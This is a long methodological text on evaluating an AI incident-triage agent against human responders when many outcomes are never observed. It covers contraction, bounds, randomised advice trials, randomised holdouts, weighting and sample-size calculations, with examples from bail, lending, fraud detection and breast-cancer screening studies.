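In the rollback example, the responders' first action fixed 84% of incidents and the agent's would have fixed 69%. Suppose the 69% estimate covers only 88% of incidents, because in the other 12% the agent would switch off a single feature, which no responder has tried. If switching off the feature never works, the agent fixes 61% of all incidents, and if it always works, 73%. The agent is therefore at least 11 points behind, and the organisation can rank the two without knowing how well the untried action works.

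The figures 61% and 73% are bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. More records of the same kind would narrow a confidence interval but not these bounds, because the same outcomes would still be unobserved. To narrow the bounds, an evaluator needs a different kind of evidence or a further assumption, which may be wrong.

### Contraction

One way to handle missing outcomes is to ask a question that can be answered using only the recorded ones. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this, called contraction, and uses bail as its example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court.

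Contraction starts with the decision-maker whose choices reveal the most outcomes, here the most lenient judge. An algorithm ranks the people this judge released by risk and removes the riskiest from the released group until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The evaluator counts the people still in the group who failed to return and divides that number by the lenient judge's total number of cases. Every outcome in this count is on record because the algorithm only removes people from the released group. If the two judges had similar caseloads, the evaluator can compare the result with the stricter judge's own failure rate.

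Suppose one analyst opens 600 of her 1,000 alerts and finds 90 real threats, while a colleague opens 400 of a similar 1,000 and finds 70. The agent drops the 200 of her 600 that it considers least likely to be real. If the remaining 400 include 84 threats, the agent's selection has found 14 more than the colleague for the same number of investigations. This result describes the agent and the first analyst together, because she had already closed 400 alerts without opening them, and the agent never had to judge those. It gives no information about an agent that would open 700 alerts or any of the 400 she closed.

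*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The algorithm predicted that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. To compare judges with similar caseloads, the researchers grouped cases by courthouse, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. They then sorted the judges in each group into fifths by leniency.

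The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. If this second group had followed the algorithm's risk ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only 2.8 points more defendants than the most lenient judges did. Detaining the full 6.6 points more in that order could have reduced failures to appear by 20.1%. All of their extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. Averaged over the four stricter groups, following the algorithm's ranking would have required 48% as many extra detentions as the judges made to get the same reduction.

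The study is better known for a larger claim, that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people. Achieving that reduction would require releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows whether they would have appeared in court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records, which assumes that information the judges had but did not record made no difference. They report similar results under fairly extreme departures from that assumption, but this evidence is still weaker than the evidence from contraction. When a vendor makes a comparable claim about an agent, it is worth asking which outcomes were observed.

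Contraction also assumes that, among released defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges are as risky on average as those released by strict ones. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants by their demeanour, which the data doesn't record, the algorithm's estimated performance would partly reflect their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this and found evidence against it. They also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and releasing defendants in the order of its predictions worked better than the judges' actual choices. Whatever made the judges depart from those predictions, perhaps mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have made their decisions worse. But responders may have useful unrecorded information, such as knowledge of a planned load test, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that human hunches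 are noise.

New York's judges also saw a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compared the algorithm with humans who already had a simple tool.

Rambachan later analysed the same 758,027 decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports this as algorithms being 20% more accurate, but the figure is a minimum share of judges and does not measure how much more accurate an algorithm would be.

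### Whether an on-call rota is random enough

Contraction requires decision-makers with similar caseloads. In New York, each case went to whichever judge was working in that courtroom, and within each group of cases the defendants' recorded characteristics were not systematically related to the judge's leniency. An on-call rota is similar, since the timing of a fault does not depend on which engineer is on duty.

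Engineers release software mostly on weekdays, so weekend shifts bring different faults, and the evaluator should compare engineers only within the same service and part of the week. The small number of shifts is a more serious problem. Six engineers taking week-long shifts share 52 a year, fewer than nine each. One bad release can fill a week with related alerts, so thousands of alerts may amount to only a few dozen independent comparisons. By comparison, the groups in the New York study averaged 909 cases and 13 judges.

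Engineers also rearrange the work among themselves. An experienced engineer may swap into the week of a risky migration, or take over an alert that a colleague found difficult. The evaluator should therefore use the rota as it stood before any swaps, and credit each alert to the person scheduled when it fired. Crediting alerts to whoever resolved them would lose whatever randomness the rota provided.

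In bail cases, a court records whether a defendant returned, regardless of which judge released them, but an alert's label depends on how well somebody investigated it. An analyst who opens 90% of alerts and spends two minutes on each will label some real threats as harmless. Contraction relies entirely on this analyst's labels, so somebody else should recheck a random sample of them.

A rota can come close to random assignment in a large security operation where software gives the next alert to whichever analyst is free, but not where analysts choose their own alerts from the queue. Random assignment is also hard to defend as an assumption for major outages, which are rare and draw in specialists. In every setting, the evaluator should check whether the cases handled by lenient and strict responders differ in severity, source or time of day, although similarity on those features can't rule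 out unrecorded differences.

### Showing the agent's advice at random

An organisation can create the random assignment itself without letting the agent decide anything. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyse a trial in which a human makes every decision but sees the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases. They show that such a trial identifies the difference in performance between the human alone and the human with the agent, but not the level of performance in either case.

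Let a wasted investigation cost 1 and a missed threat cost $l$. Let $\pi$ be the share of alerts that are real, which nobody knows. In group $z$, which is 1 with advice and 0 without, responders open a share $r_z$ of alerts that prove real and a share $w_z$ that prove harmless. They miss the remaining real ones, so their average cost per alert, or risk, is

$$R_z = w_z + l\,(\pi - r_z).$$

Random assignment makes $\pi$ the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts:

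$$R_1 - R_0 = (w_1 - w_0) - l\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

An invented trial shows how this works. The agent has assessed every alert, including those for which responders did not see its advice.

| Per 1,000 alerts | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would open, responder opened: real | 60 | 85 |
| Agent would open, responder opened: harmless | 60 | 45 |
| Agent would open, responder closed | 80 | 70 |
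| Agent would close, responder opened: real | 2 | 2 |
| Agent would close, responder opened: harmless | 48 | 28 |
| Both closed | 750 | 770 |

Per 1,000 alerts, responders with advice find 87 real threats instead of 62 and waste 73 investigations instead of 108. They therefore miss 25 fewer threats, although the total number missed is unknown and could be, for example, 5 instead of 30 or 205 instead of 230. If one missed threat is as bad as 20 wasted investigations ($l=20$), the advice saves the equivalent of $20 \times 25 + 35 = 535$ wasted investigations.

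D’Amour points out that teams can get the same answer from the number of cases they let through and the number of those that went badly, which many teams already track. For alerts, these are the number opened and the number of those that proved harmless. The difference in risk is $(1+l)$ times the change in the share of alerts that are opened and harmless, minus $l$ times the change in the share opened. Here that is $21 \times (-35) - 20 \times (-10) = -535$ per 1,000 alerts, as before.

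The method assumes that advice affects the outcome only through the human's decision. In court this is plausible if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. An alert can also influence the label, so someone who hasn't seen the alerts should confirm the labels in both groups.

The method also assumes that advice on one case does not change decisions on others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible. On-call engineers can learn from the agent's reports and use what they learn on later alerts that come without advice, which would make the advice look less useful than it is.

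### Bounding the agent alone

No group in this trial shows what happens when the agent decides, but its choices are known for every alert. When the agent and the responder make the same choice, their costs are equal and cancel. When the responder opened an alert that the agent would have closed, the record shows who was right. This leaves the alerts that the responder closed and the agent would have opened. If such an alert was harmless, the agent would have wasted an investigation, at a cost of 1. If it was real, the agent would have avoided a miss, saving $l$. These possibilities are $1+l$ apart, so the width of the bounds on the difference in risk is

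$$(1+l)\times P(D=0,\,A=1),$$

where $D=0$ means that the responder closed the alert and $A=1$ that the agent would have opened it. (Ben-Michael and colleagues number the decisions the other way round.)

In the group without advice, 80 alerts in 1,000 are of this kind, so the probability is 8%. Negative numbers in the next table mean that the agent alone would cost less than responders without advice.

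| Cost of a missed threat | Every disputed closed alert was real | Every one was harmless | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l=1$ | −0.126 | +0.034 | 0.16 |
| $l=20$ | −1.608 | +0.072 | 1.68 |

Both ranges include zero, so this group alone does not show which is better. But a wide range does not mean that the two answers are equally likely. The agent does better if at least 4 of the 80 alerts were real when $l=20$, or at least 18 when $l=1$. These thresholds are often more useful than the width of the range, because the head of a security team may have a well-founded view on whether 4 in 80 is plausible.

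Evaluations should also bound the difference in risk directly, rather than bounding each side's risk and checking whether the ranges overlap. With $l=20$, the risk for responders without advice could be anywhere from 0.11 to 16.7, because all 830 alerts they closed might have been real. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 750 alerts that the agent would also have closed, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

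The second group narrows the bounds. The agent would have opened 200 alerts in each group. Responders without advice opened 120 of these and found 60 real and 60 harmless, so between 60 and 140 of the 200 were real. Responders with advice found 85 real and 45 harmless, so between 85 and 155 were real in their group. Random assignment makes the true number about the same in both groups, so it must be between 85 and 140, which narrows the range from 80 alerts to 55.

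This is why D'Amour says that pooling both arms of the trial can give tighter bounds than contraction, which would use only the group that opened the most alerts. The evaluator takes the higher count of real threats from one group and the higher count of harmless alerts from the other. Adding the two groups' counts would be a mistake, because nobody knows how many of the alerts opened in one group would also have been opened by the other group's responders. If one group has the higher count of both, the other group doesn't tighten the bounds.

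In this example, pooling shows that at least 25 of the 80 disputed alerts in the group without advice were real, so the agent alone beats those responders whenever $l$ is above about 0.3. Pooling doesn't show whether the agent alone also beats responders who have its advice. With $l=20$, the difference between the two could be anywhere from −1.07 to +0.08.

These calculations don't account for chance. With 1,000 alerts in each group, the difference between 60 and 85 has a margin of error of about 23, so a real trial would need several thousand alerts per group. Splitting the alerts by type can also tighten the bounds, because the group with the higher count may differ from type to type, but it leaves fewer alerts for estimating each count.

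Ben-Michael and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, which is to follow an AI only for the kinds of case in which it beats the human even at the unfavourable end of the bounds. This protects an organisation from handing over work on weak evidence, but it also favours existing practice. If responders never open a certain kind of alert, the worst case is always that all such alerts are harmless, so the rule would never let the agent open them.

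Another limitation is that the framework scores a decision by whether the threat was real, not by what investigating it would have achieved. Failing to investigate an intrusion that had done all its damage before the alarm fired still counts as a serious miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the results of both possible decisions requires stronger assumptions.

### The Dane County trial

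Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the framework on their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, scores the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime, using age and eight or so facts about criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw this recommendation in a random half of cases. In the October 2024 version of the paper, they analyse interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

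| Decision and recommendation | Judge without PSA (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions for any of the three outcomes. An increase in agreement is therefore not enough to show that advice helps.

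The PSA deciding alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge. For violent crime, it would also have made significantly more mistakes overall, counting both kinds equally. The bounds could establish this because in most disagreements the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, so the person's behavior after release was recorded. These cases made up 20.7% of defendants, and bail would have been needless for most of them, since only 5% of all defendants were recorded as committing a new violent crime. Even if the judge was wrong to impose bail on all of the 9.4% whom only the PSA would have released, that could hardly make up the difference.

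An incident agent would be similarly easy to judge if it mainly closed alerts that people open. But organisations often want an agent to catch the alerts that people miss, and those have no labels.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also evaluated a large language model that had played no part in the trial. It classified defendants less accurately than the judge did, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is a poor guide to current ones. The design is still useful because an organisation that has run one such trial can use its records to bound the performance of each new version of its agent, provided that the records include everything the agent needs as input.

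### What further assumptions buy

Randomly assigning alerts to different analysts can serve the same purpose as randomly assigning advice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the identity of the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the truth. Each analyst's records then give a minimum number of real threats and a minimum number of harmless alerts, and the evaluator uses the highest of each. If one analyst is the most likely to open every kind of alert, whatever the unrecorded circumstances, that analyst's records set both the lower and upper limits on the number of real threats. (A passage in the paper's appendix attributes the upper limit to the strictest decision-maker, but the algebra it uses for the lower limit implies that the most lenient one sets both.) This method assumes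 that the rota is as good as random and that all the analysts label equally well.

An evaluator can also limit how much the unopened alerts differ from the opened ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) does this with a number $\Gamma$. Among alerts that look the same on record, the odds that a closed one is real must lie between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times the odds for an opened one. $\Gamma=1$ means that the responders' unrecorded knowledge made no difference. In the example, half of the alerts of the disputed kind that responders opened without advice were real, so the odds were 1. With $\Gamma=2$, between a third and two thirds of the 80 closed ones (27 to 53) were real, and the agent does better at both values of $l$. This conclusion holds until $\Gamma$ reaches 3.7 with $l=1$, or about 22 with $l=20$.

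More data from the same process cannot be used to determine $\Gamma$, and a value that seems large can be far too small. In the earlier load-test example, a single remark in office chat was enough to create a large difference between opened and closed alerts. Of the 200 opened alerts, 120 were real, compared with only 40 of the 800 closed ones. The odds that an alert was real were 1.5 for opened alerts and about 0.053 for closed ones, so $\Gamma$ would have to be at least 28.5.

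Mansouri tested the effect of assuming the wrong $\Gamma$, using loans whose repayment was known. He hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that corresponds to $\Gamma=3$, then tried to rank three prediction models by their losses on the worst 5% of loans. Over 20 different patterns of hidden outcomes, bounds with the correct $\Gamma$ ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided. When he assumed $\Gamma=1$, he could rank all 120 pairs in the tests on the worst 5% and the worst 10%, but 16 of those rankings were wrong.

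Domain knowledge can tighten the bounds. Suppose an earlier audit showed that at most 10% of alerts are real. In the trial, that is at most 100 per 1,000, and responders without advice had already found 62, so no more than 38 of the 80 disputed alerts can be real. Combined with the minimum of 25 from pooling, this narrows the range from 25–80 to 25–38. But attackers' methods and detection rules change. If the true share has risen to 15%, a calculation that still assumes 10% gives the same narrow range, which may exclude the true number, and the evaluator cannot tell this from the result.

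Agreement among experts is another source of labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes for cases where experts decide so consistently that their decision is probably right. For example, if every analyst closes alerts from a nightly backup job, the evaluator labels those alerts harmless. De-Arteaga and colleagues later tested a version of this method in simulations that hid the outcomes of screened-out cases during training but used the true outcomes of all cases to score every method. Their method performed best in every simulation except the one designed to trigger its known failure mode.

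Consistency is a riskier guide in incident response, because responders often follow the same runbook. If twenty engineers close an alert because the runbook says to, their agreement reflects only the judgement of whoever wrote it. Labels based on what responders agree about can help train an agent, but they can't show that it does better than the responders on those alerts. When it is unclear whether the experts are right, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using the filled-in labels to evaluate a model. The evaluator could score an incident agent with and without these labels and see whether the conclusion changes.

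### Several goals and the worst cases

Organisations may care about more than average cost. A provider might want its triage rule to have low error rates for both large and small customers, and to open a similar share of each group's alerts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies the accuracy–fairness frontier, the set of results that no other rule can match on all three measures and beat on at least one. The share of alerts opened depends only on the rule's decisions, so the missing labels affect only the two error rates.

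The October 2026 draft shows that an evaluator can sometimes reject an existing rule without assuming anything about why labels are missing. The evaluator tests whether any possible set of missing labels would put the rule on the frontier. If none would, the draft constructs a single replacement that reduces errors for both groups without widening the gap between them, whatever the missing labels are. To locate the frontier itself, the evaluator must assume missingness at random and positivity, the same two conditions that apply when scoring an agent on the incidents it escalates. The theory applies to a fixed rule based on recorded features, such as a severity threshold, but not to responders who use what they hear from colleagues. The draft does not yet include an application to real data, so it isn't known how often the test would reject a rule that organisations use.

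A low average loss can also include rare disasters. Mansouri derives bounds on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose people opened a quarter of all alerts and half of those were real. On the opened alerts, a program that calls every alert harmless is wrong as often as one that calls every alert real. If all the unopened alerts were harmless, the first program would have an average loss of 0.25 over its worst half of cases, and the second would have a loss of 1. If they were all real, the figures would swap, so these records can't establish which program has the lower loss.

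His simulations also separate the two kinds of uncertainty. When the sample grew from 1,000 cases to 100,000, the width of the range he could certify fell from 0.61 to 0.15. The part caused by missing outcomes, which no larger sample would remove, stayed at 0.09.

Mansouri then applied the method to 390,644 loan applications from 2012, of which 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. One of three models had the smallest losses in the worst 5% of cases when evaluated on those loans alone, but the largest when evaluated on all applicants, even with $\Gamma=1$. This reversal relies heavily on extrapolation, since none of the roughly 181,000 applicants with credit scores below 660 had received a loan. It still shows how much a ranking can depend on whether the evaluator counts only the cases with observed outcomes.

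Recovering some of the missing labels can narrow the range, especially if they are chosen well. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how uncertain the outcome is and how much knowing it would change the model's loss in the tail, divided by the cost of finding out. In the tests with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about a fixed model, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random.

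However, a narrow range does not show that an agent is good. A program that gives every alert a 50% chance of being real has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so its worst-case error is known exactly. In Mansouri's loan data, a constant 50% forecast had much smaller tail losses than the fitted models but a higher average loss. An organisation that limited only tail risk could therefore reward an agent for never making a confident forecast.

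Recovering labels also helps only with outcomes that exist and that somebody can still find, such as whether a closed alert was real.

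## Keeping a random share of incidents for human responders

Nobody can reconstruct human decisions later, so an organisation that wants to compare them with the agent's after deployment has to keep sending some incidents to people, and it should choose those incidents at random. The incidents in this randomized holdout then differ from the agent's only by chance, even in characteristics that no log records.

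Some lenders do this by granting a few loans regardless of the applicant's credit score. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went at least three months into arrears, compared with 39% of the 39,579 that Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The random loans were needed to measure a scoring model's true AUROC, which was about 0.80, and to check other estimates against it. Estimates based only on accepted loans were off by about 0.12, and reweighting those loans to resemble all applicants gave an error of 0.13. A new method that fills in the missing outcomes with repeated random draws based on applicants' scores reduced the error to 0.01.

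The default rates may not be comparable, though. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the rate among accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%, which is lower than the rate among the random loans. The data must therefore omit many rejections, or the random loans came from a riskier group or period. An organisation evaluating an agent can avoid this problem by continuously drawing the held-out incidents from the same stream as the agent's.

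### Making the assignment

The software that receives alerts should randomly assign each incident to the agent or a human responder before the agent sees it. If the agent triages first, the alerts it closes can't be assigned to humans, and sampling only from the incidents it escalates would repeat the bias in the earlier 1,000-incident example.

One simple method is to combine the incident's identifier with a secret key and convert the result into an effectively random number between 0 and 1. With a 10% holdout, incidents with numbers below 0.1 go to human responders. The same identifier always gives the same number, so nobody can redraw until they like the result, and an auditor can check every assignment. The software should log each incident's probability of going to a human, because the share may change and the analysis has to use the probability that applied at the time.

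The agent should keep running in shadow mode on held-out incidents, so that the evaluator gets both a human and an agent diagnosis. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version called random disclosure. Every patient has both tests, but the doctor sees the result of only one, chosen at random. Researchers can then compare the two groups as in any trial and also look separately at patients whose tests disagree. An organisation can collect both diagnoses only for the held-out incidents, because having people investigate the agent's incidents too would cancel the savings from deploying it.

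Incidents will sometimes pass between the agent and people after being randomly assigned, and the evaluator should still count them in their original group. Suppose 100 incidents are assigned to people and 100 similar ones to the agent, and 90 in each group are resolved. The agent passes its ten hardest incidents to engineers, who resolve five, and it resolves 85 of the remaining 90. Counting only the incidents the agent kept would give it a success rate of about 94%, compared with 90% for people, even though both groups had the same results.

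| Success rate | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counted by who handled the incident | 86% | 94% |
| Counted by the original assignment | 90% | 90% |

The comparison by assignment measures the performance of an agent that can call for help, which is what the organisation would deploy, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform without that help.

If engineers hand the agent 20% of the incidents held out for them, a true difference of five points shows up as about four, and the evaluator needs about 56% more incidents to detect it. Engineers should write down their own diagnosis before asking the agent for help, so that the evaluator can compare the two.

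### When one fix prevents the next incident

Randomly assigning incidents can mislead if the handling of one incident affects others, which statisticians call interference. Suppose a memory leak crashes a service four times a day until someone repairs it. The agent restarts the service in five minutes each time, while an engineer takes an hour to find and repair the leak. Per incident, the agent looks twelve times as fast. But over a week, the agent alone would allow 28 crashes and 140 minutes of downtime, compared with 60 minutes for the engineer. If random assignment sends even one crash to an engineer, the repair prevents further crashes in both groups, so the agent's record omits the later crashes it would have allowed.

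Stripe, which processes online payments, had a related problem when it let a random share of suspected frauds through to check its fraud model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat points out that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so those payments are not independent. His solution is to allow or block the whole payment session. Similarly, an organisation could randomly assign the first incident on a service to humans or the agent, keep that assignment for any others on the service over the next seven days, and then compare total downtime.

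If services depend on each other, or several alarms share a cause, it may be safer to assign a whole service for a week. This leaves fewer independent comparisons, because incidents on the same service tend to go well or badly together. With $m$ incidents in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the required number of incidents grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 incidents per service per week and a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator needs 1.95 times as many incidents. Assigning all services to either people or the agent for a whole week at a time prevents interference between services but gives only 52 units a year. Engineers may also have to handle on Monday a fault that the agent left unrepaired on Sunday, so the evaluator may need to leave a gap between periods.

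Engineers can also apply what they learn from the agent's reports to held-out incidents, as they can in a trial of its advice. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem for medical risk scores and suggests having some staff handle only held-out cases. This is hard to arrange on a small team, and the engineers who handle the held-out incidents may be better or worse than their colleagues. Choosing them at random and rotating them reduces the second problem.

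### Holding out severe incidents less often

An organisation that expects the agent to respond faster may not want to withhold it during a major outage. It can reserve a smaller random share of severe incidents for human responders and give each of those incidents more weight in the comparison. The severity rating must come from the original alarm, because a rating people assign later partly reflects how well the response went.

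| | Routine | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a month | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of being held out | 10% | 2% |
| Held out, on average | 90 | 2 |
| Weight of each held-out incident | 10 | 50 |

Each incident held out for human responders is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of being held out, and each incident the agent handles is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of going to the agent. Evaluators use the same inverse propensity weighting on human records, but here the organisation knows the propensities because it set them.

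The estimate is unbiased but can be very unstable. In one month, each severe held-out incident represents 50 of the 1,000 incidents, so its outcome alone moves the estimated human success rate by five points. After a year there would be about 24 such incidents, and the estimated success rate for them could still have a margin of error of about 20 points.

Excluding severe incidents would avoid the instability, but the evaluation would then contain no evidence about how people would have handled them. Its result would apply only to routine incidents, which may account for very little of the damage. Some organisations instead want people to handle nearly all severe incidents. They can give the agent a random 2% of these and weight each one by 50 in the agent's results.

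Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments its fraud model would block so that it can estimate how much fraud the model catches. In Manapat's invented example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 flagged payments, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds among those flagged. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

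Manapat prefers to let more payments through near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest risk scores. The budget for deliberate losses is limited, and payments near the threshold provide the most information. But if Stripe lets through one in 10,000 of the riskiest payments, each has a weight of 10,000. The team's first chart of the model's performance over a rolling 90 days jumped sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The team can use the same data to test any number of new models, an advantage over a trial that compares only two.

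Random tax audits select rare but important cases with higher probability to learn more about them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divides tax returns by features such as income and self-employment, then selects at random within each group. Accounting Today reported that the programme's first sample, of about 46,000 returns, included extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw valid conclusions about them. If severe incidents matter most, an evaluator would likewise learn more by randomly assigning them to human responders more often than routine ones. The 2% share is a compromise to limit possible damage.

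### How many incidents the comparison needs

Suppose an organisation wants to detect a difference of five percentage points when accuracy averages 88%, for example 85.5% against 90.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of finding this one if it does. If the two sides handle different incidents, the number needed in each group is approximately

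$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 660.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) gives a slightly more exact version of the formula with the same result. Each group needs about 540 incidents to compare 88% with 93%, and about 780 to compare 83% with 88%. Roughly 660 per group would also give an 80% chance of showing that the agent is less than five points worse than people if both are 88% accurate.

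Using both diagnoses of each held-out incident requires fewer cases. Incidents where both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference, so the calculation depends on $q$, the share where exactly one is right. With a difference of $d$, the number of incidents needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

| Exactly one side is right in | Incidents needed | Time at 100 held out a month |
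|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 | 3.1 months |
| 15% | about 470 | 4.7 months |
| 21% (errors unrelated) | about 660 | 6.6 months |
| 24% (the two never err together) | about 750 | 7.5 months |

At 15%, the paired test takes nearly five months. It also needs less adjudication, because it requires a reliable verdict only on incidents where the two diagnoses differ. That would be at most about 90 of the 470 in this example, compared with about 1,320 incidents for the unpaired test. Estimating either side's accuracy still requires checking a sample of the incidents where the diagnoses agree.

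The value of $q$ is hard to guess in advance. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, based its sample size on the cautious assumption that its two tests would never miss the same patient, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Stark and colleagues propose starting from the smallest possible $q$, which here is 5% and gives an initial target of about 155 incidents. The evaluator then estimates $q$ from those incidents and recalculates the target without looking at which side is ahead. Recalculating this way does not increase the chance of a false positive, but stopping as soon as one side appears to be ahead would.

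The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's, which compares the number of incidents only the agent got right with the number only people got right. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the basic and mid-p versions have considerably more power than the exact conditional version or the one with a continuity correction. An evaluator whose software defaults to one of the two less powerful versions may need more incidents than the table shows.

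### Comparing what happened after the decision

Pairing works for diagnoses but not for recovery times, because either the agent or the human responders act on each incident, but not both. The evaluator has to compare recovery times between the held-out incidents and the agent's incidents, and these times vary widely. If about two thirds of incidents last between 0.3 and 3.3 times the median, detecting a 20% reduction in recovery time takes about 450 incidents in each group.

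Hot and colleagues describe a more efficient design for decisions that can wait for both answers. Researchers run both tests on every case and randomise only the cases where the results disagree, since the treatment would be the same in the others. Suppose the agent and an engineer propose different actions in 20% of incidents. A five-point difference in success over all incidents then means a 25-point difference among the incidents where they disagree. If about half of these incidents end well, about 60 in each group would be enough to detect the difference, which requires about 600 incidents in total. However, the doctor or engineer learns that the case is disputed and may treat it more carefully. The design also requires an engineer to investigate every incident, so it suits a trial before deployment better than a permanent holdout.

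The largest trial here is MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. MASAI therefore compared humans alone with humans assisted by AI, and provides no direct evidence about AI working alone.

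Its main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count an increase of up to 20% as no worse, so the AI-supported group passed, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

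Interval cancers are a good outcome to measure because they come to light whichever way radiologists read the scan. A higher detection rate is weaker evidence, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading work. For incident agents, the nearest equivalent to an interval cancer is a failure or customer complaint that reveals a fault after someone has closed the ticket. Such outcomes are rare, so measuring them requires large samples. MASAI had only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women.

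Timing also affects what a trial can show. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants, with detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.052). The researchers had planned this analysis as a safety check and continued the trial.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the paired design of ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study. Two radiologists and the AI read each scan, and the radiologists could not see the AI's result. Scans above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists even if neither of the first two had flagged them. Similarly, a shadow agent on held-out incidents could send its most serious disagreements to a reviewer after the responder has recorded a decision. This may catch missed threats, but if the reviewer then acts, the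 result is no longer a human-alone outcome.

### How large a holdout is worth its cost

A larger holdout gives better evidence but leaves more incidents without the agent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues analyse this trade-off for medical risk scores. Doctors treat patients with high scores, which prevents some of the illness the scores predicted. A new score trained on these patients would underestimate their risk. Training it instead on a random group whose doctors did not see the old score avoids this problem.

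Let $N$ be the total number of patients and $n$ the number held out. If each held-out patient costs $k_1$, and each remaining patient costs $k_2(n)$ under a score trained on $n$ people, the total cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)(N-n).$$

If more data reduces the cost according to $k_2(n)=c+a/n$, the total is lowest at

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1-c}}.$$

The best holdout therefore only doubles when the number of patients quadruples. Large populations need a smaller share.

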